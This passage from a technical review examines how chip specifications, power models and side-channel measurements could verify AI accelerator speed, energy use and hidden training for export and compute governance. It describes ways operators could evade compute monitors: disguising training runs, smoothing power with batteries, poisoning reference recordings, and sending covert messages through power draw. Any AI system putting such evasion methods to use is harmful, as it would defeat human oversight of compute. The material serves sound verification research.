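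Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified AI accelerator. A fetch unit takes 20 cycles to bring in four instructions and puts them in a buffer with room for eight. The accelerator then sends them in order, taking one cycle each, to a memory unit that loads data or to a compute unit. Each unit holds one instruction at a time and has its own extra place with a single token to enforce this limit. An instruction must take the token to enter the unit, which returns the token when the instruction finishes.

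The memory and compute delays vary in the example. Suppose a load takes 10 cycles and a multiplication takes 30. The program is load, multiply, load, multiply, and each multiplication needs the data from the load before it.

| Cycle | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The fetch guard finds four tokens and locks them |
| 20 | Four instruction tokens arrive in the buffer |
| 21 | The first load enters the memory unit and starts |
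| 22 | The first multiplication enters the compute unit but has no data yet; the second load must wait because the memory unit is full |
| 31 | The first load finishes, so the first multiplication starts |
| 32 | The second load enters the memory unit and starts |
| 42 | The second load finishes; the second multiplication must wait because the compute unit is full |
| 61 | The first multiplication finishes |
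| 62 | The second multiplication enters the compute unit and starts |
| 92 | The second multiplication finishes |

The delays add up to 104 cycles, but the program takes 92 because some of the work overlaps. Loading data twice as fast would save only 5 cycles, while multiplying twice as fast would save 30. A peak-speed figure can't show this difference because it is calculated as if every unit were always busy.

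### What the model can predict and prove

Ma and colleagues built tools that turn an LPN into a fast simulator, a readable formula or a proof. They tested them on five open-source designs: the AI accelerator VTA, an image decoder, a DNA matcher, a network switch and a chip that packs messages for transmission. The VTA model has 506 lines, while the circuit's source code has 6,628.

The simulator's predictions differed from a cycle-accurate simulation of the RTL by 1.7% on average and by at most 10%. It was up to 7,821 times faster because it calculates only timing. On the whole VTA workload, it reduced the simulation time from 119 minutes to 19 seconds. These comparisons used simulated circuits, so they don't show how well an LPN predicts the speed of a manufactured chip. A smaller test on real hardware ran the image decoder on a programmable chip connected to an ordinary computer, and the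 average prediction error over 40 images was 1.9%.

The readable formulas are less accurate. For the image decoder, the formula is

$$\text{cycles} = \frac{\text{blocks}}{4} \times \max(18n + 36,\ 509),$$

where $n$ is the average number of non-zero values in each block after compression. At the decoder's clock speed of 75 MHz, a 10,000-block image takes about 17 milliseconds if $n$ is 26 or less, and about 25 if $n$ is 40. The formula assumes that the same unit is the bottleneck throughout, which fails when some parts of an image are more compressed than others. Its average error was 7%, and its largest 23%. For VTA, the only AI accelerator of the five, the figures were 19% and 59%. VTA runs programs of thousands of instructions, so its formulas are also too long to be useful to a human reader.

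A proof covers every input of a given kind. The tool groups inputs that make each transition run the same number of times and move the same number of tokens. For each group, it writes the finishing times as formulas, then uses the theorem prover Z3 to find the longest or shortest possible total time. For 18 small image blocks at 90% compression, it proved in under two minutes that decoding takes between 1,717 and 2,290 cycles.

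An export official would care most about the smaller number, because a proven minimum time is also a maximum speed, which a laboratory can't establish with speed tests. But the proof is about the LPN, so it holds for the chip only if the LPN is accurate. An LPN also measures time in clock cycles, because engineers settle the clock speed after writing the RTL, so somebody would still have to establish how fast the clock can run.

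Ma and colleagues left general-purpose GPUs for future work, and caches are one likely difficulty. How long a read takes depends on what is already in the cache, so the model would have to track the cache's contents and would lose much of its simplicity. The method suits chips that have a fixed function or run simple programs. Ma and colleagues give Google's TPU as an example of a fixed-function chip.

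The group has since worked on simulating complete systems. EPFL lists a 2025 paper, *Fast End-to-End Performance Simulation of Accelerated Hardware–Software Stacks*, and a tool called NEX. NEX runs the ordinary software on a real processor and simulates only the accelerators, either from their RTL or with DSim, a simulator based on LPNs. Only the accelerator's driver needs changes, and they are small. NEX should help account for delays between the processor and the accelerator, which a model of the accelerator alone would miss.

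### Who would vouch for the maker's own model?

Ma and colleagues expect the maker's engineers to write the LPN, since they know the design. One engineer with no previous knowledge of the network switch needed three days to understand its RTL and less than three hours to write the model. Ma and colleagues suggest checking a finished LPN against the RTL with the maker's own tests, and hope to automate this with formal proofs. Outsiders without the RTL can't repeat these checks. Makers worried about trade secrets could publish a model with coarser delays, but it would be less accurate and give an inspector less to test.

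An independent laboratory could instead compare the model's predictions with a real chip. If the chip finished a job in less time than the model's proven minimum, the declaration would be false. If it always took longer, that would prove little, because the laboratory's software might be slow or the chip might have a faster mode that nobody had switched on. An LPN would still help, because it commits the maker to a prediction for every job, while a datasheet commits it only to a single peak speed. The laboratory would therefore have many more chances to detect an understated speed.

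Chip makers have reasons both to overstate and to understate speed. Customers pay more for a faster chip, but an export official may refuse a licence for one. As long as both read the same datasheet, a maker that understates its chip's speed risks losing sales. This protection is weaker for a chip made for one restricted market, because the maker could privately tell its few large customers the real speed.

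US rules already limit when a datasheet is sufficient evidence. A factory that makes advanced logic chips must generally presume that a chip belongs in category 3A090.a, and a datasheet can overcome this presumption only if it comes from a designer that BIS has approved or that meets conditions on location and reporting. Otherwise, the factory or an approved packaging company can overcome it by attesting that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. If the package has no high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The November 2026 rule narrowed these options for designers in certain countries, according to The Legal 500.

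The factory can estimate the transistor count by multiplying the chip's area by the highest density its production process allows. The estimate may be far too high, but if it is under the limit, the true count is too. This check uses only facts the factory already has, and a later firmware update can't add transistors. It is too crude to replace TPP, because a chip with 31 billion transistors could use most of them for memory and very few for arithmetic.

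## Can a specification certify how much power a chip draws?

A specification can set a ceiling on a chip's power, and the rated power on a datasheet is roughly such a ceiling. Certifying a particular program's power draw is harder, because a chip can draw two-thirds more power when it runs the same instructions on different data. Regulators care about power partly because an inspector can measure it from outside the chip, without relying on the owner's software.

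### Where the power goes

A chip uses energy whenever its circuits switch between 0 and 1, and it leaks some current even when nothing switches. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, use the standard formula

$$P = \alpha C V^2 f + P_{\text{stat}}.$$

Here $C$ is the capacitance of the circuits (how much charge they hold per volt), $\alpha$ is the fraction of it that switches in a given clock cycle, $V$ is the supply voltage and $f$ is the clock frequency. $P_{\text{stat}}$ is the power the chip draws even when nothing switches. It is mostly leakage and grows as the chip gets hotter. Memory traffic belongs to the switching term, because moving a number further switches more wires. Fetching a number from main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as fetching it from on-chip memory.

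At a fixed voltage, doubling the clock frequency $f$ doubles the switching power but halves the time, so the switching energy of one operation doesn't depend on $f$. That energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, which usually has to rise with the clock frequency. Raising the voltage from 0.9 to 1.1 volts makes each operation use about 1.5 times as much switching energy.

Kimpson and colleagues measured the other factors on an A100 by running one matrix multiplication in 60 combinations of number format, data and data location.

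| What changes | Most expensive case compared with the cheapest |
|---|---|
| Number format (32-bit to 8-bit) | 13.5 times |
| Values in the matrices | 1.88 times |
| Whether the data stay in the cache | 1.04 times |
| Voltage (assumed, not measured) | about 1.5 times |

Energy use ranged from 0.786 picojoules per operation for 8-bit zeros to 19.5 for 32-bit numbers chosen to flip many bits. A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule, so a chip that does a trillion operations per second at one picojoule each draws one watt. Where the data was stored made little difference here because a large matrix multiplication reuses each number many times. It would probably matter much more when a language model answers a single user, because memory traffic then dominates energy use.

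Power draw also depends on the data being processed, which is the hardest factor for a specification to account for because an ISA defines one multiplication instruction for all values. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) reports tests in which an A100 multiplied two 16,384 × 16,384 matrices of 64-bit numbers 100 times in a row. With every entry of the first matrix set to 2 and every entry of the second set to 0.5, the GPU drew about 239 watts. With random entries, it drew about 398 watts, or 67% more, and ran 4% slower. Changes from one number to the next affected power more than the numbers themselves did. The GPU drew as much power with a matrix that was half zeros as with a fully random one if the zeros were evenly mixed in.

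Newer GPUs seem to behave similarly. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites experiments by Gregersen and colleagues in which the choice of data changed an A100's power draw by almost 40%. They repeated some of the tests on an H100 and two other GPUs.

Two chips of the same model can also draw different amounts of power. Bhalachandra and colleagues cite earlier work that found variation of up to 20% between processors, mainly from manufacturing, although the three machines in their own experiment differed by less than 2%. To certify one energy figure per instruction, a maker would have to fix the data, voltage and temperature, and allow a margin for variation between chips.

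### Rated power and power caps

The rated power on a datasheet, often called thermal design power, is how much heat the cooling system must be able to remove during sustained work. The A100 in these experiments is rated at 400 watts. The rating doesn't predict how much energy a job will use, since the same multiplication drew from about 60% to 100% of the rated power depending on the data.

To confirm the peak power declared under the January 2026 export rule, a laboratory would therefore need to choose its test data carefully. On the A100, matrices filled with one repeated number would have given a figure 40% too low.

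Firmware keeps the chip near its power limit by reacting to the power it draws, so the limit applies over a period of time, and the chip can exceed it briefly before the firmware responds. In *FinGraV* (2024), a study of an AMD GPU, the first few runs of a large matrix multiplication raised power sharply, and the firmware then lowered the clock frequency. A lower frequency also allows a lower voltage. Reducing both by 10% cuts switching power by about 27%, because switching power is proportional to $fV^2$.

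A power cap also slows the chip down on data that would otherwise push its power above the cap. This probably explains why random data slowed down the A100, which was already running at its limit. Gregersen and colleagues chose a matrix size that avoided consistent throttling, and found that the average running time stayed the same whatever the data.

Firmware usually caps power for the whole chip. According to *CompPow* (2026), commercial GPUs don't let users set a frequency limit for every major component, so an inspector couldn't ask an operator to restrict only the arithmetic units this way. Owners can also lower a GPU's power limit, and a firmware update may change the power cap or a speed limit.

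### Energy interfaces

A datasheet gives one power figure for all programs. *The Case for Energy Clarity* (Chung, Kuo and Candea, 2025) proposes that each hardware or software component should come with an energy interface, a short program that takes the same input as the component and returns the energy the component would use. The idea comes from performance interfaces, which do the same for time.

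Higher-level interfaces call lower-level ones. For example, the interface of a web service that recognises objects in photographs would call its neural network's interface, which would call those of the GPU's operations. The energy used also depends on facts that aren't in the input, such as whether the service has already stored an answer for that photograph. Chung and colleagues treat these facts as random variables, so the interface returns a probability distribution instead of one number.

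Their experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The interface, which Chung and colleagues wrote by hand, adds up five terms:

$$E = P_{\text{static}}\,t + e_{\text{instr}}N_{\text{instr}} + e_{\text{VRAM}}N_{\text{VRAM}} + e_{\text{L2}}N_{\text{L2}} + e_{\text{L1}}N_{\text{L1}}.$$

The first term is the constant drain multiplied by the running time $t$. The second is the number of instructions multiplied by the energy per instruction. The remaining terms are the same kind of product for reads and writes in the GPU's main memory (VRAM) and its two levels of cache. The time and the counts depend on the batch size and the number format, and the energy constants come from small test programs run on each GPU.

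The predictions for generating up to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) had an average error of 0.70% and a maximum error of 0.93% on an RTX 4090. On an RTX 3070, the average was 6.06% and the maximum was 8.11%.

These results show that a sum of five terms can predict the energy of one regular workload, at least on two gaming cards. The error was almost nine times as large on one card as on the other, so a data-centre GPU would need its own test. Such GPUs use a different kind of memory, and large models need many of them connected, but the formula has no term for the connections. It also uses the same energy value for an instruction whatever data is processed. This may be adequate for one model generating ordinary text, but it would predict equal energy for the two A100 runs whose power draw differed by 159 watts.

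Chung and colleagues compared their predictions with the GPU's built-in readings, so the errors they report don't include any error in the readings themselves. They call the experiments preliminary and the use cases easy. They also warn that energy may not divide neatly into components, because heat from one circuit can change the energy used by its neighbour. If a maker hasn't published an interface, outsiders can estimate one from measurements, but the estimate probably wouldn't be good enough for a formal proof.

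### How accurate are the built-in readings?

NVIDIA GPUs report their own power through a software library called NVML and a command-line tool, nvidia-smi. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang and Adámek, 2023) tested over 70 GPUs and found that the A100 and H100 measured power during only 25% of the running time. Suppose a GPU draws 700 watts for a quarter of each cycle and 100 watts for the rest. Its average is 250 watts, but a sensor that sampled only the busy quarter would report 700, and one that sampled an idle quarter would report 100. An operator who knew the sampling times could lower the reported figure by scheduling work outside them.

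Later studies found that accuracy depends on which reading one uses. *PowerSensor3* (2025) compared an external sensor with the built-in readings of two workstation cards. On NVIDIA's RTX 4000 Ada, the instantaneous reading matched the sensor reasonably well but missed fast changes, while the older averaged reading was useless for measuring the energy of a single GPU routine. The readings from AMD's W7700 matched the sensor closely. *FinGraV* studied a GPU that averages power over a millisecond and found a measurement error of about 20% for a long matrix multiplication and 80% for a short one.

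*Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) measures energy by subtracting two readings of a cumulative energy counter, rather than using NVML's power readings, which are one-second averages. This is sensible for short jobs, but nobody outside NVIDIA seems to know the counter's guaranteed accuracy. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites NVIDIA documentation for a ±5% error in power readings. Kimpson and colleagues point out that this figure applies to the Fermi and Kepler generations, which are more than a decade old, and that NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for the A100's energy counter.

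An external meter can be far more accurate, but it measures more than the chip. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) connected a calibrated meter, with an error of 0.07% of the reading plus 0.04% of its range, to a server with four H100s. The meter measured the whole server, including the processors and losses in the power supplies, so the difference between its reading and the GPUs' own readings is not a measure of the GPUs' error.

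### Can a meter limit hidden computation?

Every operation costs energy, so it seems that an inspector with a trusted meter could calculate the most work a chip might have done. Kimpson and colleagues tested how well this works against an operator who declares some work and secretly does more. The largest amount of hidden work that the energy reading can't rule out is

$$C_{\text{hidden}} = \frac{(r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}})\,C_{\text{declared}} + \Delta E_0}{r_{\text{hidden}}}.$$

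The $r$ values are the highest and lowest plausible energies per operation for the declared work, and the lowest energy per operation for the hidden work. $\Delta E_0$ is the uncertainty in the energy that the chip uses without computing. Hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

Suppose the operator declares 16-bit work that takes 42% of an A100's capacity, or about 131 trillion operations per second. At 2.19 picojoules per operation, this work could draw 287 watts. With data that takes less energy to process, at 1.10 picojoules per operation, it draws only 144 watts, which leaves 143 watts for hidden work. The A100's idle power varied from 63 watts when cold to 96 watts just after heavy work, which together with meter error adds another 41 watts of uncertainty. The resulting 184 watts could power about 360 trillion 8-bit operations per second at 0.51 picojoules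 each. That is 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit peak, and it just fits into the remaining time.

The figure of 1.16 is a worst case in which the operator reaches every favourable extreme at once. Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 of the chip's capacity. Either result is far too loose for enforcing a limit on training.

If an energy interface predicted the declared work's energy use exactly, the 143 watts of uncertainty would disappear, but an operator could still hide about 81 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a quarter of the 16-bit peak, because idle power is uncertain. Under the most restrictions that Kimpson and colleagues considered, including an inspector who reruns the declared work at a known clock and voltage, the limit falls to 0.059 of that peak. If that held for a facility with 10,000 A100s, the operator could still hide 10<sup>24</sup>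 operations, the lowest proposed ceiling on training, in about two months.

These figures come from the built-in energy counter of one GPU model, whose clock the experimenters couldn't lock. The calculation assumes that the inspector has confirmed by other means that the declared work ran.

### Telling training from inference

The pattern of power over time is more informative than the total. Each training step runs data through a model, computes how the model's weights should change, and then updates them. The update is limited mostly by memory speed, so power tends to dip briefly while it happens. Inference, which means using a finished model, has no update step.

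*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports a test of whether a GPU's built-in readings can reveal training. Nine readings, including power, temperature and memory use, were recorded once per second in 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. A classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3% of runs that weren't training, which would mean many false alarms in a large data centre. When training was disguised in the hardest ways, which the classifier hadn't seen before, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%. Classifiers trained on gaming cards often scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs. The method also needs protected hardware, since an operator who controls the software could report false readings.

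An inspector's own sensor avoids that last problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one H200 and took 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. They then disguised training in four ways and tested each disguise on a classifier trained with only the other three. For three of the disguises, the classifier detected at least 99% of the disguised training. The fourth mixed inference with occasional updates to a small add-on to the model, and detection fell to between 48% and 88%. Adding a rule to detect the dip during updates raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by between 28% and 69%.

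The inspector can also learn what permitted work looks like and flag everything else, without having to guess how the operator might hide other work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. All the AI workloads used the same small model, and the operator did not adapt its methods to the monitor.

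This method depends on the reference recordings containing only permitted work. The inspector makes them on the operator's hardware, and the monitor sets its alarm threshold so that 5% of them would exceed it. If the operator secretly trains during slightly more than 5% of the recordings, the threshold rises to the level of training. In Kimpson's experiment, adding 18 five-second recordings of training to 340 of permitted work was enough to cause this. The monitor then missed every recording from one run that trained alongside inference, and it raised fewer alarms on permitted work. Testing the monitor with undisguised training didn't reveal the fault, because the monitor still caught more than 99% of such training.

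Putting a probe on every GPU would be expensive, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a single meter for a whole facility. Large training runs alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and the paper's method tracks this rhythm as the rate changes. It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter must take at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, like those in NVML's power readings, detection fell to about 32%.

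The operator's best disguise was to drastically vary the amount of work in each training step. One version hid 73% of the five-minute samples, but the inspector still caught 87% of such runs within a day. In a small training experiment, the operator needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. The simulated power traces for training are based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to devise the inference model themselves and haven't checked it against a real facility.

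A large battery between the chips and the meter could remove the rhythm from the meter's readings without slowing down training. It would charge while the chips exchange results and discharge while they calculate, so the meter would show a constant load. An operator might have an innocent reason to install one, since large swings in power cause problems for the electricity grid. The inspector could place a second meter between the battery and the chips. But if the batteries are inside the server racks, that meter has to go there too, and the inspector loses much of the convenience of measuring from outside.

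Even an undisguised trace may become harder to classify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may grow more alike as computations. Some training methods already have a model generate many answers and learn from the best ones, so the chips are doing inference for much of the run.

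## What can a specification certify about side effects?

A side effect is a change outside a chip's architectural state that someone can observe or that disturbs other data. Examples include running time, the traces a program leaves in a cache, changes in power draw, and electrical disturbance between neighbouring memory cells, which can flip a bit that no program wrote to. A leakage contract is an addition to an ISA that states which information each instruction may reveal through such effects. Researchers have proved that several small processors satisfy one, but no maker seems to have published one for a commercial AI accelerator.

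Side effects matter to both sides of an inspection. An operator who lets an inspector clamp a probe around a server's power cables to look for hidden training will worry that the readings also reveal the model's weights or its customers' questions. The inspector worries about covert channels, which are side effects that someone deliberately uses to send a message. Even if an agreement requires a data centre to have no outside connection, a program inside could send a message by alternating between heavy and light work, and anyone able to read the building's power draw could receive it.

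### Writing down what may leak

Whether a secret leaks can depend on the program, the chip or both. Reineke gives the example of a program that waits one second if a secret bit is 1 and 100 seconds if it is 0. This program leaks the bit on any reasonable chip. A program that multiplies a number by a secret leaks only on some chips, such as those with a shortcut for multiplying by zero. A leakage contract therefore lists what the chip may leak. The chip must leak nothing else, and the programmer must keep secrets out of those items.

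Reineke builds contracts from small units called atoms. An atom $A$ consists of a condition $c_A$, which determines when the atom applies, and a function $f_A$, which gives the information revealed. For the toy processor from earlier (chip A, which divides quickly when the divisor is 0 or 1), three possible atoms are:

- For `li`, reveal the constant.
- For `div`, reveal the dividend.
- For `div`, reveal the divisor.

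A contract is a set $S$ of atoms. In the architectural state $\sigma$, it reveals

$$\mathrm{LC}_S(\sigma) = \{\, f_A(\sigma) \;:\; A \in S \text{ and } c_A(\sigma) \text{ is true} \,\}.$$

The contract trace, $\mathrm{Ctr}_S(\sigma)$, lists what the contract reveals at each instruction of a run that starts in $\sigma$. For the program `li R1, 6`, `li R2, 7`, `div R3, R1, R2`, the trace with all three atoms is {constant 6}, {constant 7}, {dividend 6, divisor 7}. With only the divisor atom, it is {}, {}, {divisor 7}. The trace contains no clock cycles, so a programmer can work it out from the ISA without knowing anything about the chip.

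Let $\mathrm{Obs}(\sigma, \mu)$ be everything an attacker sees when the chip starts with visible state $\sigma$ and hidden state $\mu$. Reineke's attacker sees the cycles in which instructions retire. The chip satisfies the contract if, for all $\sigma$, $\sigma'$ and $\mu$,

$$\mathrm{Ctr}_S(\sigma) = \mathrm{Ctr}_S(\sigma') \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Obs}(\sigma, \mu) = \mathrm{Obs}(\sigma', \mu).$$

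If two runs have the same contract trace, the attacker must not be able to tell them apart. Both runs start from the same hidden state, because otherwise data left in the cache by earlier work could make them differ.

Chip A satisfies the contract with only the divisor atom. Its timing depends on which instructions are divisions and on their divisors, and two runs with the same trace agree on both. This contract reveals more than necessary, since the timing shows only whether the divisor is 0 or 1. An atom that reveals just that fact gives a stronger contract, one that allows less to leak. Chip B, which lacks the shortcut, satisfies an even stronger contract that reveals only that a division took place.

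Chip A violates the contract that contains only the dividend atom. Suppose it divides 84 by 1 in one run and 84 by 42 in another. Both traces are {dividend 84}, but the first division takes 1 cycle and the second takes 32. One such pair of runs is enough to show that a chip violates a contract.

### Why security carries over to other chips

A program is secure under a contract if its contract trace does not depend on its secrets. In symbols, $\mathrm{Ctr}_S(\sigma) = \mathrm{Ctr}_S(\sigma')$ for all $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ that contain the program and differ only in secret data. Guarnieri and colleagues proved the theorem that makes contracts useful: if a program is secure under a contract, and a chip satisfies that contract, then

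$$\mathrm{Obs}(\sigma, \mu) = \mathrm{Obs}(\sigma', \mu)$$

for the same pairs of states, so the attacker learns nothing about the secrets. The proof is short. Security under the contract makes the two traces equal, and the definition of satisfaction then makes the observations equal.

The theorem protects secrets on every chip that satisfies the contract, which conformance to an ordinary ISA does not do. For example, the program `li R2, 7`, `div R3, R1, R2` always has the trace {}, {divisor 7} under the divisor contract, so R1 can safely hold a secret. Without the first instruction, the program is secure only if R2 is public.

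Every program would be secure under a contract with no atoms, but hardly any real chip could satisfy it. A contract that reveals the whole architectural state protects nothing, although every chip satisfies it. Between these extremes, cryptographers usually settle on constant-time programming, which assumes that an attacker may learn which instructions a program runs, which memory addresses it uses, and the operands of any instruction whose timing varies. Programmers must then make sure that no secret affects any of these.

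The theorem is more useful to the operator than to the inspector, because it protects secrets only in programs written to keep them. A program on chip A could send a 1 as a slow division and a 0 as a fast one. At an average of 16.5 cycles per bit and a 1 GHz clock, it would send about 60 million bits per second to anyone who could watch instructions retire, and the chip would still satisfy its contract. To rule this out, the inspector would have to check the program against the contract, which requires a copy of the program.

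### Small processors with proofs

*Specification and Verification of Side-channel Security for Open-source Processors via Leakage Contracts* (Wang, Mohr et al., 2023) presents LeaVe, the first tool to check a processor's RTL against a leakage contract. LeaVe joins two copies of the processor into one circuit and assumes that both produce the same contract trace. It starts with the guess that every register and wire holds the same value in both copies, then drops each guess that a counterexample refutes until the remaining ones are certain to carry over from one cycle to the next. If one of these is that both copies retire instructions in the same cycles, the contract holds for every program and runs of any length.

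LeaVe relies on other tools to check that the processor computes correct results. Wang and colleagues proved that, for a processor that complies with its ISA, LeaVe's check is equivalent to checking the full contract. Separating the two checks also saves time, cutting verification of a simple two-stage processor from 33 hours to less than 2.

The table shows the strongest contract that they could prove for each of five designs, all of which use the RISC-V instruction set.

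| Processor | What the contract lets an attacker learn | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|
| DarkRISCV, two stages | Which instructions run | 7 minutes |
| Sodor, two stages | The same, plus the outcome of each branch | 1.6 hours |
| Ibex, small version | The same as Sodor, plus whether a divisor is 0 and whether memory accesses are aligned | 24.7 hours |
| Ibex with a one-line cache | The same as Sodor, plus whether a divisor is 0 and all memory addresses | 23.3 hours |
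| Ibex with a variable-time multiplier | The same as small Ibex, plus the numbers being multiplied | 21.5 hours |

Some of these leaks are easy to miss. Sodor always predicts that a branch will not be taken, and loses time when it is. Suppose a branch compares two registers but leads to the next instruction either way. The program runs the same instructions whether or not the registers are equal, but the timing reveals whether they are.

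The proofs assume that no interrupts or errors occur and that debug mode is off, and they cover only an attacker who sees when instructions retire. Each proof took about a day, even though Ibex, a production-quality core, has two pipeline stages and is far simpler than a data-centre processor.

Lau and colleagues removed some of these assumptions with Granite, a method for proving correctness and confidentiality together. They applied it to a four-stage processor with branch prediction, interrupts and input/output. To prove that timing is independent of secrets, they compared the processor with a shadow copy that holds dummy data and receives only what the contract reveals. If the two always take the same number of cycles, the real data can't have affected the timing.

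To prevent the interrupt leak described earlier, Granite requires that the choice of when to respond to an interrupt depend only on public information, but otherwise leaves that choice to the designer.

The proof also exposed a gap in the contract. Lau and colleagues began with the constant-time rules, which reveal memory addresses, branch conditions and whether a multiplier's input is zero. They could not complete the proof until they added writes to two registers that control interrupts. One holds the address the processor jumps to when an interrupt arrives, so a secret stored there would affect which instructions run next. Earlier work that verified software against a constant-time contract had missed this. An inspector should therefore be wary of a contract that nobody has tried to prove against a circuit.

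Lau and colleagues then combined the hardware proof with an automatic check of a compiled program for Salsa20, an encryption algorithm, to get a single theorem that this program doesn't leak its key or message through cycle-by-cycle timing on this processor. A mistake in the contract can't invalidate the theorem, because the contract is only an intermediate step. The theorem still depends on a simplified model of memory and on a 200-line program that translates the design into a standard hardware language. It covers a single thread and excludes leaks through power draw and attacks that require physical access to the chip.

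In 2022, Bloem and colleagues used power contracts, which state what an instruction may reveal through power draw. According to Reineke, they verified the Ibex processor against power attacks, but had to define by hand how its internal states correspond to those in the contract. Such a proof also needs a model of how a circuit's signals affect its power draw, and somebody has to check that model against a real chip.

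### Deriving a contract from the chip

A maker without a contract could derive one from the design. Mohr, Guarnieri and Reineke did this in *Synthesizing Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts for RISC-V Open-Source Processors* (2024). They started with 762 candidate atoms and generated pairs of slightly different programs. They then simulated the processor running each pair and recorded which pairs an attacker could tell apart by timing. An optimiser chose a set of atoms that accounted for every observed difference while flagging as few harmless pairs as possible. The resulting contracts have 82 atoms for Ibex and 77 for CVA6, a larger core that can run Linux.

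This method showed that Ibex's timing reveals whether memory accesses are aligned. Ibex's documentation describes how the core handles memory requests, but nobody had established that this handling leaks information.

A contract derived from tests can miss leaks that the tests did not trigger. Mohr and colleagues built a contract for Ibex from 100,000 pairs and tried it on 2 million others. It accounted for 99.93% of the pairs that an attacker could tell apart, but the theorem requires 100%. A later paper, *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (2025), combines this approach with LeaVe. Reineke reports that the resulting contracts come with proofs, although people still have to think of suitable atoms.

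### Commercial processors: tests and partial guarantees

Outside researchers don't have the design files of commercial processors, and Reineke suspects even the makers can't use current proof methods, because their processors are too complex. Some methods handle larger open designs by proving less. VeloCT, for example, works on BOOM, an open processor that executes instructions out of order, but it only identifies instructions that are safe to use with secret data. It excludes all branches and memory accesses, even those that involve only public data.

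Researchers therefore test commercial chips. They generate a program and two inputs that give the same contract trace, run both on the chip, and look for a difference that an attacker could see. Reineke describes several results:

- Scam-V, a tool that chooses its tests with a theorem prover, led to the discovery of a vulnerability in Arm's Cortex-A53.
- Revizor, which generates tests at random, rediscovered Spectre and other known leaks. An improved version found several unknown ones in Intel and AMD processors.
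- Hofmann and colleagues tested how processors behave when an instruction causes an error, and found three vulnerabilities.

Testing can disprove a contract, but passing a test is only weak evidence that the contract holds. Geier, Hajipour and Reineke (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts*, point out that testers of commercial chips can't see the hidden state, so they rely on known attack techniques to detect differences. They would miss a leak that no known technique can read. Geier and colleagues instead simulated two copies of an open processor side by side and favoured tests that made the hidden states diverge in new ways. This method found contract violations in BOOM faster than testing without such guidance. A chip maker could do the same with its own RTL, and an auditor could ask for the results.

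Guarnieri and colleagues showed that modern out-of-order processors violate the ordinary constant-time contract because of speculation. Their alternative contract also lets a processor leak the memory addresses it uses on wrongly predicted paths. Out-of-order processors can satisfy this contract, at least in the simplified model used for the proof, but programmers then have to check the wrongly predicted paths too. The hardware defences in the study do not restore the ordinary contract, but they help confine an untrusted program to its own memory, which is useful when customers share a machine.

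Ordinary processor architectures already offer narrower guarantees. Arm has Data-Independent Timing (DIT), Intel has Data Operand Independent Timing (DOIT), and RISC-V has the Zkt extension. Each lists instructions whose timing does not depend on the data they process. Software must turn on DIT and DOIT, but the Zkt guarantee always applies on processors that support it.

Reineke explains why these guarantees are not yet full leakage contracts. DOIT and Zkt guarantee that a listed instruction's timing does not depend on its data, but it may still depend on addresses, constants written into the instruction, and the instruction's encoding. For unlisted instructions, a programmer must assume that all operands leak. None of the three guarantees rules out timing differences caused by speculation, so a program that uses only listed instructions on its secrets could still leak them. The guarantees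 also cover only timing, so a chip could meet them and still reveal data through its power draw. Turning them into exact contracts remains an open research problem.

### GPUs and other AI accelerators

The contracts that researchers have proved all concern general-purpose processor cores, not AI accelerators. In *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, Islam, Tabassum and colleagues (2025) list timing, power draw and electromagnetic radiation among the known ways to extract information from AI hardware. They found no standard platform for checking the security of such chips. Most research has concentrated on GPUs, while chips such as Google's TPUs and Groq's language processing units have received little attention.

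NVIDIA's H100 offers confidential computing, which isolates a customer's work from other software on the machine and uses attestation to show that the isolation is on. Islam and colleagues say it defends against software exploits, physical attacks, broken cryptography, and attempts to restore old firmware or replay old messages, but they do not list side channels. An operator could therefore have a valid attestation and still not know what its chips' timing reveals.

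A timing contract for AI work might be simpler than one for general software. An ordinary matrix multiplication runs the same instructions and uses the same addresses whatever numbers the matrices contain. If the tensor cores' timing didn't depend on the data, the values of the weights could stay secret under the constant-time rules. The sizes of the matrices and much of the model's structure would still leak. Users' text would be harder to protect, because a language model looks up each word in a table at an address that depends on the word, and the length of an answer affects how long the chip runs.

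Power limits complicate this because they can turn a power leak into a timing leak. This probably happened when the A100 ran 4% slower on random numbers than on repeated ones. A contract for that chip would have to allow every multiplication to leak something about its inputs, or apply only while the chip stays below its power limit. Firmware would have to enforce that condition, which tools like LeaVe can't check because they work on RTL.

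A GPU also runs thousands of threads that share caches and memory, so one customer's work can slow down another's. Granite's proof covers one thread and assumes its model of the memory system is correct. Extending the proof to a GPU would require verifying the parts of the chip where customers are most likely to affect one another.

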